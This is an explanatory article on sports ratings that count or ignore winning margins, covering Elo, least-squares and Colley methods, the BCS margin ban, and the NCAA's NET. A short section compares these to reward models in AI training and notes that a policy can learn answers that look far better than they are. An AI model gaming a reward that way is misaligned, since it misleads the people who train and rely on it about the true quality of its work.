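# Scoring the size of a win: how ratings that count margins get gamed, in sport and in AI training

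## What a margin tells a rating, and what it asks of the team

A sports rating is a number that estimates how strong a team or player is from past results. Leagues use ratings to seed tournaments and pair opponents, and bettors use them to forecast games. Whoever designs a rating has to decide whether to count only who won or also the margin, which is the size of the win in points or goals. AI developers face the same decision when they score one answer against another, and they often use the same formulas.

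In an invented game of American football, Team A leads Team B 31–10 with five minutes left, keeps its best players on the field, scores two more touchdowns and wins 45–10. A win-only rating, which ignores the score, records that A beat B, just as it would have if A had run out the clock at 31–10 or won 11–10. A margin rating records a win by 35, and would have recorded a win by 21 if A had run out the clock. The margin surely gives more information about the two teams than the win alone. But A's coach had some choice about whether to pursue the last 14 points, and a rating that counts them gives the coach a reason to do so.

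Which rating is better depends partly on what it is for. Feldman (2026), in *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings*, separates predicting future games from judging which team has earned a place in a championship, and notes that the "best" team and the "most deserving" one can differ. Someone who wants a forecast will care about A's 35 points, while someone handing out tournament places may count all wins equally.

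### Elo and the Bradley–Terry model

The best-known win-only rating is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, which in a game without draws is simply the probability of winning. After the game, each rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the expected one. Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, set out the usual version:

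expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

A's new rating = A's old rating + 16 × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constants 16 and 400 are conventions. Suppose A starts at 1600 and B at 1400. The 200-point gap gives A an expected score of 0.76, so the win adds 16 × 0.24 = 3.84 points to A's rating. A moves up to 1603.84 and B drops by the same amount, to 1396.16. If B had won, A would have lost 12.16 points. The calculation doesn't use the margin of victory. As Moreland and Superdock (2018) point out in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, the winner gains the same number of rating points for a 1-point win as for a 10-point win.

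The formula for the expected score is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each competitor has a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the odds. On the Elo scale, a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one, and A's gap of 200 means odds of about 3.2 to one. The model also applies outside sport. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) fits it, with the same 400-point convention, to votes in Compar:IA, a French arena where people choose between two chatbots' responses.

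Elo and Bradley–Terry are more closely related than their shared formula suggests. Holý and Černý prove that Elo's update moves the ratings in the direction that most rapidly increases the probability of the latest result under the Bradley–Terry model. In effect, Elo fits that model one game at a time. They also prove that if the ratings match the players' true skills, each player's expected rating change from a game is zero, whoever the opponent is. A heavy favourite will probably gain a little but may lose a lot, and the two cancel out on average.

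### A rating built from margins

The simplest margin rating doesn't use probabilities. Massey's undergraduate honours thesis, *Statistical Models Applied to the Rating of Sports Teams* (1997), has a chapter on least-squares ratings, and the method is now often named after Massey. Each game gives an equation in which the winner's rating minus the loser's rating equals the margin. A season's equations almost always contradict one another, so the method picks the ratings that minimize the sum of the squared errors. As *An Empirical Study of Least Squares Ratings for USA Ultimate Frisbee* (2022) explains, a team's rating is roughly the number of points by which it should beat an average team.

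Suppose the example also has a Team C. A beats B by 35, A beats C by 22, and B beats C by 5. If the three ratings must sum to zero, least squares gives A +19, B −10 and C −9. *The Massey's method for sport rating* (2017) shows that any such rating is the sum of the average rating of the team's opponents and the team's own average margin. For A, these are −9.5 and +28.5, which add up to +19.

If A had stopped at 31–10, its margin over B would have been 21, and the ratings would have been A +14.3, B −5.3 and C −9. A's last two touchdowns therefore raised its rating by 4.7 points and lowered B's by the same amount. They also dropped B below C, a team that B had beaten and that did not play in this game. A rating that counts only wins would never put C above B on these results.

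Such disagreements are easy to find. *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments* (2025) ranks one four-player tournament by Massey's method and by Colley's, a closely related method that ignores scores, and the two rankings swap third and fourth place. *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* shows that least squares can rate a competitor lower because of an extra win. If competitor 1 beats 3 comfortably and 3 beats 4 comfortably, the equations imply that 1 should beat 4 by a larger margin, so a merely comfortable win over 4 falls short of that margin and lowers 1's rating.

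Elo can also use margins. In Holý and Černý's version, the update is proportional to the actual margin minus the margin the ratings predicted, so a narrow win over a much weaker opponent can lower the winner's rating. The update also has no upper limit, whereas in the win-only system above a single game can move a rating by at most 16 points.

### What a win-only rating throws away

We can calculate fairly precisely how much information a rating loses by ignoring the score. Suppose the margin between two teams follows a normal curve with mean d, the true difference in strength, and standard deviation s, the variation due to luck. The rating is an estimate of d. Fisher information measures how precisely a result lets us estimate an unknown quantity, and doubling it is equivalent to playing twice as many games. One observed margin carries information 1/s² about d.

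A win-loss result reports only whether the margin came out above zero. Write z for d/s, so that the better team wins with probability Φ(z), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. Write φ(z) for the height of the curve at that point. A small change in d moves the win probability by φ(z)/s per point. The information in a yes-or-no result is the square of that slope divided by the result's variance, Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)). Dividing by 1/s² leaves the share of the margin's information that survives:

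share kept = φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

*Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2017) uses this expression to study sensors that can send only one bit per reading. The expression peaks at 2/π, about 64%, when z is zero, and falls steadily as z grows. The table applies it to football, with s set to 15 points.

| True difference (z) | In points | Better team wins | Information kept | Win-only games equal to one margin |
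|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 15 | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 45 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

A rating that ignores the margin loses a tolerable amount of information when the teams are equal, but a lot in a mismatch, where the result just confirms what everyone expected. Without the score, the rating can't distinguish a 30-point favourite from a 40-point one.

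The figure of 15 comes from *Converting College Football Point Spread Differentials to Probability* (Sides, Harvill and Sides, 2022). It found that margins in 2021 college football games with similar betting spreads had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The spread is the bookmakers' forecast of the margin. More than 17% of games that season had spreads above 20 points, and at a spread of 20 the win-loss result keeps just under a third of the information in the margin. Professional football has far fewer mismatches. The paper cites a count of nine games with spreads above 20 since 1976.

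The normal curve is a visibly imperfect approximation for football. Teams score mostly in threes and sevens, so 9.6% of college games in the historical data end with a margin of exactly three, compared with 3.6% under the curve that Sides and colleagues fitted. The percentages in the table are therefore only a rough guide to the size of the loss.

Forecasting tests point the same way. *Ranking rankings* (2013) compared win-only and score-based versions of eight ranking methods by testing their predictions on 222 seasons of American sport. The score-based versions usually predicted better in college football and college basketball. The study does not draw the same conclusion for professional basketball or baseball. This pattern roughly fits the formula, since college schedules contain more lopsided games. College football teams also play few games, so each game supplies more of the evidence.

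A rating can recover much of the lost information by changing the margin that counts as a win. In a mismatch, the win-loss result is uninformative because its threshold of zero is far from the expected margin. If the threshold is near the expected margin, so that the question is whether A won by more than 30, the yes-or-no answer again carries close to 64% of the information. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) shows that one round of such adjustment is enough to reach the best possible efficiency when many readings are available. Moreland and Superdock do something similar in sport by redefining a win as a win by more than n points and keeping a separate Elo rating for each n. But this gives a team that needs to win by 31 a reason to keep scoring when it is already ahead by 28.

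All of these numbers rest on the assumption that both sides try equally hard from start to finish and that neither changes its play because of the rating. Otherwise, d is no longer a fixed quantity that the margin measures with some noise.

The first half of the assumption is doubtful even when nobody is thinking about ratings. *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (2013) found that in NBA basketball a team's chance of scoring next falls as its lead grows, so leads tend to shrink. The paper's preferred explanation is that leading teams rest their strong players and trailing teams send theirs back on. If so, final NBA margins understate the gap between the teams. In college football the chance of scoring next rises with the lead, by about half a percentage point for each point of the lead. Unequal skill alone would produce this pattern, since better teams both build leads and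 score more often, so it isn't evidence that teams run up the score.

### The value of one more point

We can now look at the game from A's side, with A leading 31–10 and five minutes left. A is the rated party, meaning the team, player or AI model that can influence the margin and whose rating depends on the result.

Under win-only Elo, A gains 3.84 rating points by winning this game and loses 12.16 by losing it, a difference of 16. Another touchdown is therefore worth 16 rating points times whatever it adds to A's chance of winning. If scoring 14 more points would raise that chance from 99.9% to 100%, they are worth 0.016 of a rating point. Almost any downside outweighs that, and trying to score late can injure a starter or deny a substitute the chance to play, so it makes sense to rest the starters.

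A linear margin rule gives every point the same credit, whenever a team scores it. In a 12-game season, one more point raises a team's average margin by a twelfth of a point, so the two late touchdowns add about 1.2 points to A's least-squares rating before any adjustment for opponents. The first two touchdowns, scored when the game was still undecided, added just as much. A designer can reduce the credit for large margins with a cap, beyond which extra points don't count, or a taper, which makes each further point count for less.

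A rating that measures strength by margin works best when both teams play hard for the full game. The linear rule encourages this, and gives even the losing team a reason to keep defending. But the rating becomes less accurate when some teams are more willing than others to keep playing hard. If two equally strong teams reach 31–10 every week, and one coach stops there while the other goes on to 45–10, the rating will show a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the coaches' choices.

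A rated party that takes notice of a margin rule has several things it can do about it.

The obvious way to game a margin rating is to run up the score, adding points after the winner is no longer in doubt. We can roughly calculate how much of this a margin rating can tolerate before it becomes worse than a win-only one. Take a team that plays 12 games against opponents of known strength, with s at 15. If the opponents are its equals, an undetected habit of adding a little over three points a game wipes out the advantage of using margins. If the team is 30 points better than its opponents, the habit has to reach about 11 points a game. Running up the score is easiest in mismatches, but a margin rating can also tolerate more of it there, because that is where the margin adds the most information beyond who won.

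A team can also game a rating by choosing its opponents. Feldman lists strategic scheduling, along with running up the score, among the manipulations that a ranking should resist. Elo's balance of gains and losses protects against strategic scheduling only while the ratings are accurate. A team that spots an overrated opponent can expect to raise its rating by playing it, whether or not the rule counts margins. A team just above a qualifying line may prefer not to play at all, to avoid the risk of dropping below it. Under margin rules, a favourite that fears a narrow win also has reason to avoid weak opponents who defend well. *The temporalized Massey's method* (2017) notes that a team with a few good performances against strong opponents can end up with an extremely high, unearned rating, which gives such a team a reason to stop playing early.

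Holding back is the reverse of running up the score. A player who loses on purpose, or wins by less than they could, lowers the score expected of them in later games, which makes that score easier to beat. This is worth doing when a low rating brings an advantage, such as an easier division.

Finally, the two sides can collude. In Elo and in least squares the winner's gain is the loser's loss, so an opponent who cares only about its own rating has no reason to help. It would need a payment, a returned favour or some prize outside the rating. But margins make the favour easier to grant. Instead of one side having to throw the game, as under a win-only rule, the better team can still win and the two sides need only agree on the score.

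There is little doubt that teams respond to what the rules reward. *Effort of rugby teams according to the bonus point system* (Fioravanti, Neme and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of awarding points in rugby tournaments and found that teams' effort differed between them, first in a game-theoretic model and then in match data. It is much harder to show that a particular team widened a particular margin to raise its rating. The margin rule gives A an incentive to keep scoring at 31–10, but the final 45–10 is weak evidence that A acted on it, because coaches also leave starters in out of habit, for practice, or because they dislike the other coach. Proving that the rule was the cause would take more evidence, such as a change in late scoring when only the rule changed.

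### The same formula in AI training

Many developers of language models train them on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula is again Bradley–Terry, in which the probability that people prefer the first answer depends on the difference between the two scores, just as A's chance of beating B depends on the difference between their ratings. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce answers that earn higher scores. Where a human reader would be slow or expensive, developers also use an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores other models' outputs.

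A bare choice between two answers is a win-only result, showing "which option is preferred but not how strongly" (*Preference Learning with Response Time*, 2025). A developer can also ask people to label preference strength, meaning how much better one answer is, or infer it from their behaviour. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used the time people take to choose as a clue to preference strength. Response times improved the estimates considerably when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. Similarly, in the football table, the margin adds most in mismatches.

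An important difference from sport is that the margin in AI training is a judgment. On a football field, the teams produce the margin and the scoreboard adds it up. In AI training, the policy produces the answers, but the gap between them has no size until a labeler, a reward model or an AI judge puts a number on it. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a platform where volunteers compare videos and can say how much better one is than the other. Its developers found plain Bradley–Terry a poor fit for such reports, because a volunteer who rates two videos as equal contributes nothing under that formula.

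A margin can grow too large in two ways. The rated party can widen it, as A did with its last two touchdowns, or as a policy does when it learns to write answers that look far better than they are. The labeler or judge can overstate it by calling a slight preference a strong one, which can't happen with a football score.

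## College football removes the margin from its computer rankings, 1998 to 2013

For most of the twentieth century, the top division of American college football had no championship tournament. More than a hundred teams played 11 or 12 games each, the leading teams often didn't play each other, and journalists and coaches voted on which was best. In 1998, six large conferences (leagues of colleges) and the independent Notre Dame created the Bowl Championship Series, or BCS, which sent two teams to a title game. A four-team playoff replaced it after the 2013 season.

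At first the BCS added up four numbers for each team, and the two teams with the lowest totals became the finalists. The first number was the team's average place in two polls, one of Associated Press (AP) journalists and one of coaches. The second was its average place in several computer ratings, the third was its schedule-strength rank divided by 25, and the fourth was its number of losses. In 1999 Florida State came first in both polls and every computer rating, played the sixth-hardest schedule and lost no games. Infoplease's *Final Bowl Championship Series Rankings for College Football's 1999-2000 Season* gives its total as 1.0 + 1.00 + 0.24 + 0 = 2.24. The computer ratings, known as "the computers", were formulas that belonged to newspapers, academics and hobbyists. One came from Kenneth Massey, the student who wrote the least-squares thesis.

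Margins could affect the total through the computers, if their formulas used scores, and through the polls, if big wins impressed voters. Roy Kramer, the conference commissioner who led the design, kept margins out of the schedule component. According to Bennett (2018), Kramer asked Jeff Sagarin, whose ratings appeared in *USA Today*, for a schedule formula that ignored scores, so that teams would have no reason to run them up. Sagarin wrote one but thought it was flawed because it ignored so much relevant data.

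### Limiting the value of blowouts

None of the BCS's three original computer ratings gave unlimited credit for margins. The *Seattle Times* rating did not use scores, while Sagarin's and the *New York Times*'s gave no credit for margins beyond about four touchdowns, according to the Los Angeles Times article *He Should Know It's Time to Call Off the Wildcats*. The article followed a November 1998 game in which Kansas State, leading Baylor 42–6, scored another touchdown on the final play. The Daily Bruin (1998), the student newspaper at UCLA, one of Kansas State's rivals for the title game, called this an apparent attempt to climb the BCS standings. Kansas State's coach said he had tried to call a time-out to prevent the play. Baylor's coach wondered why, in that case, Kansas State had thrown a 31-yard pass to set it up.

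Kansas State's touchdown was worth nothing to the computers, because it raised the margin from 36 points to 43 and they capped margins at four touchdowns. The BCS's media director said as much at the time, and estimated that margins had at most an 8% effect on the standings. We can't know what Kansas State intended, but if it was padding its score for the computers, it had misunderstood them. That's quite possible, since few coaches knew what was in the formulas. UCLA had dropped from first to third after a close win over Stanford, and its coach, Bob Toledo, concluded that the BCS wanted teams to score heavily as well as win.

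The BCS added five more computers in 1999 without deciding how they should treat scores. By December 2000, according to *Sports Illustrated*'s *Compute This* (2000), only the *Seattle Times* rating ignored the margin, and one of the newcomers, the Dunkel Index, relied on it heavily. That month Florida State finished second, 0.32 of a point ahead of Miami, although Miami had beaten Florida State 27–24 in October. Five of the eight computers ranked Florida State first.

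The BCS responded in July 2001 by adding a bonus for beating highly ranked teams and moving away from margins. Rosenblatt (2001), in *BCS Tweaks Formula For Choosing Teams For Its Title Game*, quotes the BCS coordinator, who said excessive margins had distorted the computer ratings. The BCS dropped the Dunkel Index. *The New York Times* reported that the BCS also dropped the newspaper's own rating, which already scaled back runaway wins, after the paper declined to change its formula. The replacements were Wesley Colley's rating, which used only wins and losses, and Peter Wolfe's, which capped the margin at 21 points. Richard Billingsley removed the margin from his formula, where its weight had already fallen from 40% to 5%. Massey wrote a separate version of his rating for the BCS that did not use scores. According to Palm's CBS Sports series *The BCS Era*, these changes left four of the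 eight computers counting margins.

Kramer told *The New York Times* that big scores had probably swayed the polls more than they had swayed the computers. No change the BCS made in 2001 or afterwards stopped poll voters from seeing the scores.

### Nebraska, Oregon and the 2002 ban

Miami was unbeaten in the 2001 season, and the argument was over which team should play it for the national title. Nebraska had lost badly to Colorado late in the season and had not played for its own conference title. The BCS still ranked Nebraska second, 0.05 of a point ahead of Colorado, and put Oregon fourth, although both polls had Oregon second.

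Rosenblatt (2002), in *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula*, reports that the four win-only computers ranked Oregon second, third, third and third, while the four that counted margins ranked it sixth, seventh, seventh and eighth. The BCS discarded each team's best and worst computer rankings and averaged the other six, which gave Oregon 4.83. If all eight had ranked Oregon as the four win-only computers did, its average would have been just under 3. Other teams' averages would have changed too, but two points was a lot in standings where 0.05 decided second place.

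Close wins hurt Oregon. The BCS's new coordinator, Mike Tranghese, recalled that the team had won about half a dozen games by less than a touchdown. The Miami Hurricanes' *Big Deal In the BCS*, an AP story from December 2001, calculated that a single close win had also hurt Colorado, which would have reached the title game if it had beaten Oklahoma State by 17 points instead of three. "Squeakers hold you down," said David Rothman, who ran one of the four computer rankings that still counted margins.

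On June 25, 2002, the BCS banned the margin from the computer ratings altogether, with the stated purpose of stopping teams from running up the score to improve their standing. Tranghese added that "the coaches didn't want it and the athletic directors didn't want it". The Vindicator's *Victory margin is target of BCS* reports that Tranghese had emailed all eight raters, offering them a choice between removing the margin and leaving.

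Concern about running up the score doesn't fit the 2001 dispute very well. All four computers that counted margins already gave diminishing credit for large wins, so a team 30 points ahead had little or nothing to gain from them by scoring again. The difference between winning by three and winning by 17, which cost Colorado its place, was well within Wolfe's 21-point cap. The ban therefore removed the entire penalty for narrow wins, along with the little reward that remained for blowouts. Palm thinks the aim was to avoid another case like Oregon's, and notes that the 2002 formula would have put Oregon second in 2001. The BCS may have had both motives. But if it had worried only about running up the score, it could have set a lower cap for every computer, and it chose a rule that also treated a one-point win as equal to a comfortable one.

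Rothman and Herman Matthews, who rated teams for the Scripps Howard news service, refused to change their formulas and left. Matthews had rerun the 2001 ratings without margins. Tennessee had beaten Michigan by 28 points in a postseason bowl game. Without the margins, Tennessee fell from second to third and Michigan rose from 20th to 18th. Wolfe took the margin out, and Sagarin supplied a new version. The *New York Times* rating came back after a consultant removed scores from its formula. At least nine other services had applied for the place, according to AccessWDUN's *BCS changes title game formula* (2002).

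### The Colley Matrix

Colley, an astrophysicist, had no need to change anything. Colley, in *Colley's Bias Free College Football Ranking Method*, starts from a team's winning percentage and adjusts it so that a single win doesn't make a team look perfect. The starting formula is

rating = (1 + wins) / (2 + games played)

A team that hasn't played has a rating of 1/2. One win takes it to 2/3, and one loss to 1/3.

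This ignores the quality of the opponents, which matters a great deal when each team meets only about a tenth of the division. Colley's correction replaces the assumption that every opponent is average with the opponents' actual ratings. These depend on their own opponents' ratings, so the method has to find all the ratings at once. Each team supplies one equation:

(2 + games played) × own rating − sum of opponents' ratings = 1 + (wins − losses)/2

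The name "Colley Matrix" refers to the table of numbers on the left-hand side of these equations. Take the three invented teams again, where A beat B and C, and B beat C. The equations are

4A − B − C = 2

4B − A − C = 1

4C − A − B = 0

and the solution is A = 0.7, B = 0.5 and C = 0.3. The starting formula alone would have given 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A comes down a little because its opponents were below average, and C goes up because its opponents were above average. Under least squares, A's two late touchdowns against B raised A's rating and dropped B below C. Here the ratings are the same whether A won 45–10, 31–10 or 11–10.

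When teams play different schedules, the correction can separate teams with identical records. In Colley's example of five teams, two finish 1–1. The one whose opponents finished 2–1 and 2–2 is rated 0.522, and the one whose opponents finished 1–2 and 2–2 is rated 0.478.

Colley had tried several gentler ways of using scores, including the arctangent of the score ratio, which levels off as the ratio grows, and the difference between the square roots of the two scores, which shrinks the gap in high-scoring games. Another method, which evened out the distribution of scores, produced fairly sensible rankings. Colley rejected them all because any formula that uses scores will reward a bigger margin somewhere in the rankings. A rating based only on wins also avoids an arbitrary choice about how much to shrink a blowout. Colley adds that such rewards had already led teams to run up scores against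 weaker opponents, so much that in 2001 the BCS told its raters either to ignore scores or to limit margins to 21. The paper gives no examples or figures for this behaviour, and the BCS instruction is weaker evidence than a record of teams doing it, because it shows only that officials were worried.

Teams can still manipulate a win-only rating through their choice of opponents. Under Colley's equations, a team lowers its own rating by beating an opponent rated more than 0.5 below it. A team at 0.9 that beats one at 0.3 will drop slightly, no matter how large the win, so it would do better not to schedule the game. Colley prevented the most obvious manipulation of this kind by ignoring games against lower-division teams.

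### Sagarin's two versions

Sagarin disliked the ban but stayed with the BCS. In *The Computer Poll Uprising*, Sports Illustrated's oral history of the BCS raters, Sagarin recalls refusing to spoil the existing ratings and instead inventing an extra column for the BCS, called "Elo Chess" after Arpad Elo's system. Sagarin also kept publishing "Pure Points", a rating based on scores, and an overall rating that combined the two.

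In a note quoted by Bleacher Report, Sagarin described Elo Chess, the permitted version of his ratings, as very "politically correct" but less accurate than Pure Points for upcoming games. Billingsley kept a private version with margins and put its advantage at 2 to 3%. Their remarks agree with the broader tests of win-only and score-based ratings, though neither rater was a neutral judge of the ban.

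The two kinds of rating could give very different answers about a particular team. In 2010 Auburn had won several close games against strong opponents, while Boise State had been crushing weak ones. The table gives their ranks one week that November, as reported in the Associated Press' *Throw Out The Scores?*

| Team | Sagarin, with scores | Sagarin, wins only | Sagarin, combined | Massey, with scores | Massey, BCS version |
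|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auburn | 15 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Boise State | 5 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Sagarin argued that the ban was unfair to teams like Boise State. A team in a weak conference can't change most of its schedule, and if margins don't count, even an unbeaten season can raise its ranking only so far. Winning by a lot was the only way it could show that it was better than it needed to be to beat its opponents.

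In the BCS's final season it became unclear whether Sagarin's Elo Chess rating had ignored scores. A CBS Sports columnist noticed that the Elo Chess column on Sagarin's page had been renamed "Elo Score" and was now described as based on scores. A new column, "Pure Elo", had the old description, that only winning and losing mattered. The columnist concluded that the supposedly win-only rating had used scores all along. Sagarin denied this. He said that Pure Elo was an improved Elo Chess, that Elo Score was a separate formula that came from other sports, and that no official BCS report had used scores since the 2002 ban.

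The columnist's evidence was how the rankings treated lower-division teams, which the BCS removed from the list before using it. The previous week, Elo Chess had placed two of these teams in its top 60, the higher at 38th. Elo Score showed the same pattern, while Pure Elo had seven in its top 25, including one in fourth place. Elo Score looked more like the old Elo Chess column than Pure Elo did. But an improved formula can also change a ranking a lot, and the columnist admitted that only the formulas, which Sagarin had not published, could settle the question.

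The BCS could have checked but apparently never did. Massey told The Ringer (2021) that officials never validated the results: "I could've just been making up numbers". A ban on an input is hard to enforce when nobody inspects the formula. Colley had published his formula, which let the same CBS columnist find an error or two in its results over the years.

### Stern's boycott

In his paper *In Favor of A Quantitative Boycott of the Bowl Championship Series*, the statistician Hal Stern (2006) argued that raters should stop working with the BCS. He complained that it had never told them what their ratings were supposed to measure, and had then forbidden them to use the score or the site of the game. In the final 2005 rankings, one computer had Auburn fifth and another had it 15th, and without an agreed objective nobody could say which was more accurate. Commentators ridiculed the computers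 whenever they disagreed with the polls, so Stern concluded that the computers' only use was to make the polls look legitimate when the two agreed. He also believed that the arrangement was keeping fans from the tournament they wanted.

The baseball statistician Bill James joined the boycott a few years later in Slate. He objected mainly to the restrictions on the raters. He accepted that coaches might want a system that emphasized winning and gave the score less weight, but he thought it absurd to ignore the score entirely.

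Nobody seems to have published a direct answer to Stern, but several people made the case for a win-only rating elsewhere. Massey, who preferred to include scores in a comprehensive rating, told the AP that the BCS was trying to match the teams that "most deserve to play" for the title, and that the real goal of sport is to win. Jeff Anderson, co-author of the *Seattle Times* rating, argued similarly in *Sports Illustrated*. He thought that if margins counted anywhere, it should be in the polls, where voters could tell a rout from a close game with a couple of late scores. The BCS's executive director, Bill Hancock, granted that scores carried information but said the commissioners had judged the harm to sportsmanship too great. Voros McCracken, another sports analyst, worried that teams play differently late in games when margins count, which risks having "the systems drive the results instead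 of the results driving the systems".

Stern had already conceded in the essay that there is a trade-off between rewarding performance and predicting future games, so Elo Chess's weaker forecasts don't refute the ban. A prize for winning may reasonably ignore the margin of victory, as a league table does.

Still, the defence doesn't justify removing every score from every calculation. Even a rating that rewards only wins has to weight each win by the strength of the beaten team, and that team's scores in its other games help to measure its strength. The BCS could have let raters use scores to judge opponents while giving a team credit only for winning. A team that ran up the score would then have gained nothing by it, and might have hurt itself by making its opponent look weaker. This would have addressed most of Hancock's worry about sportsmanship and some of Sagarin's complaint about discarded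 data.

### Polls that could still see the score

If every rater complied, the ban removed the margin from the computer rankings. It was meant to change how teams played, but there is very little evidence on whether it did. No published study appears to compare the frequency of blowouts, or of late scoring by teams far ahead, before and after 2002. *The Influence of the Bowl Championship Series on Competitive Balance* (Dittmore and Crow, 2010) comes closest. It found that balance within each of the six founding conferences had improved since the BCS began, but it looked at how evenly teams shared wins, and its dividing line was 1998, not 2002.

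There is also good reason to expect a small effect, because voters still saw every score and their influence grew. In 2002 the computers made up about a quarter of the formula, alongside the polls, the schedule and the losses. TigerNet's *BCS Announces Changes to Formula* reports that from 2004 the BCS dropped the separate schedule and loss components and gave each of two polls and the computer average a third of the weight, so the polls decided two-thirds of the result.

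Coaches still believed that margins counted. The Sports Economist's *College Coaches Running up the Score* collects examples from 2008, including Florida's field goal against Miami with 25 seconds left, which turned a 23–3 lead into 26–3. In the Big 12 championship game, Oklahoma led by 34 points and was still throwing for the end zone with under four minutes to play. The post also lists coaches' bonuses, such as the $50,000 Florida's Urban Meyer could earn in 2006 for reaching the national title game and another $100,000 for winning it. Florida gained points in both polls after the Miami game, but teams usually gain points when they win, so this doesn't show that the field goal helped.

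In *Econometric tests of American college football's conventional wisdom* (2010), the economist Trevon Logan tested whether such scoring helps a team in the AP poll. He measured how the poll points of 25 prominent teams changed from week to week between 1980 and 2004, over more than 6,000 games. An AP voter gives 25 points to the team in first place, 24 to the second and so on. With about 65 voters, moving up one place on every ballot is worth about 65 points.

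In Logan's estimates, a win added roughly 190 poll points. Winning by more than 17 added a further 8 to 11, about what a team would gain if one voter in seven moved it up one place. In most versions of the analysis, this bonus was too small to distinguish from zero. Margins mattered much more in defeat. A heavy loss lowered a team's total by 42 to 50 points more than an ordinary one, while a loss by a field goal or less lowered it by 24 to 30 points less. An earlier version, *Whoa, Nellie! Empirical Tests of College Football's Conventional Wisdom* (Logan 2007), concludes that teams have little incentive to run up the score for AP voters, despite what coaches say.

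*Expectations and Voting in the NCAA Football Polls* (Paul, Weinbach and Coate, 2007) accounted for expectations by comparing each result with the betting spread, and reached a different answer. Teams that beat the spread gained votes in both the AP and the coaches' polls, while teams that won by less than the spread lost votes.

The two findings can both be true. Suppose one team is the favourite by 30 points and another by three, and both win by 20. Logan's main measure counts both as big wins. Paul and colleagues compare each result with the expected margin, so they count the first team as ten points below expectations and the second as 17 points above. If voters then rank the first team lower and the second higher, the average effect of a big win can be close to zero even though voters pay close attention to scores. More than a third of the games in Logan's data were big wins for the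 teams studied, so voters must have expected many of them.

For a coach deciding whether to keep scoring, the comparison with the spread is probably more relevant. Bookmakers set the spread before the game, so every late point improves the team's result against it. A 30-point favourite leading by 28 has a reason to want another touchdown, even if voters give no general bonus for blowouts. But Paul and colleagues' result doesn't show that coaches act on this. Neither study can show whether removing scores from the computer rankings changed anything, and most of Logan's seasons came before the BCS existed.

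The clearest admission by a coach came in 2010, after Missouri beat Oklahoma. Oklahoma's coach, Bob Stoops, told reporters that late in the game he had been trying to keep the margin from growing, since a heavier defeat would have looked worse to the poll voters. Logan's figures suggest that he was right to worry about the voters. The computer rankings had been barred from counting the margin eight years earlier.

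## College basketball counts every possession

In 2018 the NCAA, which governs American college sport, added margins to its official basketball rating, 16 years after the BCS banned them from football's computer rankings. The college basketball season ends with a knockout tournament. Conference champions qualify automatically and a committee picks the other teams, so a team near the cutoff depends on the committee's opinion. The men's and women's tournaments are growing from 68 teams to 76, as Chiari reports in *NIT, WBIT Reveal Bracket Format, Selection Process Changes After NCAA Tournament Expansion*.

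The men's committee had used a win-only rating, the Rating Percentage Index or RPI, since 1981. The formula was

RPI = 0.25 × team's winning percentage + 0.5 × opponents' winning percentage + 0.25 × opponents' opponents' winning percentage

Three-quarters of the RPI depended on other teams' records, so a team could lower its rating by winning. Suppose a team has won 20 of 25 games, its opponents have won 55% of theirs, and its opponents' opponents have won half of theirs. The team's RPI is 0.600. If it then beats a team that wins only 20% of its games, its RPI drops to about 0.595. Bleacher Report's *The New CBB Ranking System That Will Shake Up Who Makes March*, from February 2019, describes how teams gamed this by filling their schedules with opponents ranked around 100th in the country, whom they expected to beat, and avoiding the very weak ones.

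### The NET and its 10-point cap

The NCAA Evaluation Tool, or NET, replaced the RPI for men's teams in the 2018–19 season. Gardner (2018), in *NCAA Division I Men's Basketball Committee adopts new ranking system*, reprinted the NCAA's announcement of August 22. The developers, who included Google Cloud staff, used machine learning to find the model that best predicted late-season games, including NCAA tournament games. They capped the winning margin at 10 points so that the rankings wouldn't encourage teams to run up the score.

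The capped margin was one of five components. Two others were a team's winning percentage and the same percentage adjusted for where it played. The Team Value Index rewarded wins over good teams. The fifth component, net efficiency, was the number of points a team scored per possession minus the number it allowed. A possession is one team's turn with the ball, and since the teams take turns, both have almost the same number in a game. Per 100 possessions, therefore,

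net efficiency = 100 × (points scored − points allowed) / possessions

Net efficiency is the scoring margin per 100 possessions. In a game with 68 possessions each, a 10-point win is a net efficiency of +14.7 and a 40-point win is +58.8. The capped component treated both wins as equal, but the efficiency component gave the 40-point win four times as much credit. Bleacher Report complained that the NCAA had gone from ignoring the margin to counting it twice.

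Sports Illustrated (2019) pointed out that the first version of net efficiency also didn't adjust for the opponent. North Carolina State benefited most. It had won eight home games against teams ranked outside the top 275 by an average of 35.9 points, but had been outscored by a total of seven points in its other games. According to Bleacher Report, it ranked 112th in the RPI that February and 35th in the NET. Kansas had played the hardest schedule in the country and ranked first in the RPI, but it had won 11 of its 18 games by nine points or fewer and ranked 18th in the NET.

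On May 11, 2020, the NCAA cut the five components to two, according to The Houston Roundball Review's *NCAA Division I men's basketball committee announces change to NET in 2020-21* (2020). The NCAA kept the Team Value Index and replaced net efficiency with adjusted net efficiency, which corrects for each opponent's strength and the site of the game. It dropped both winning percentages and the capped margin. The women's committee, which had used the RPI since 1984, adopted a separate two-component NET for the 2020-21 season.

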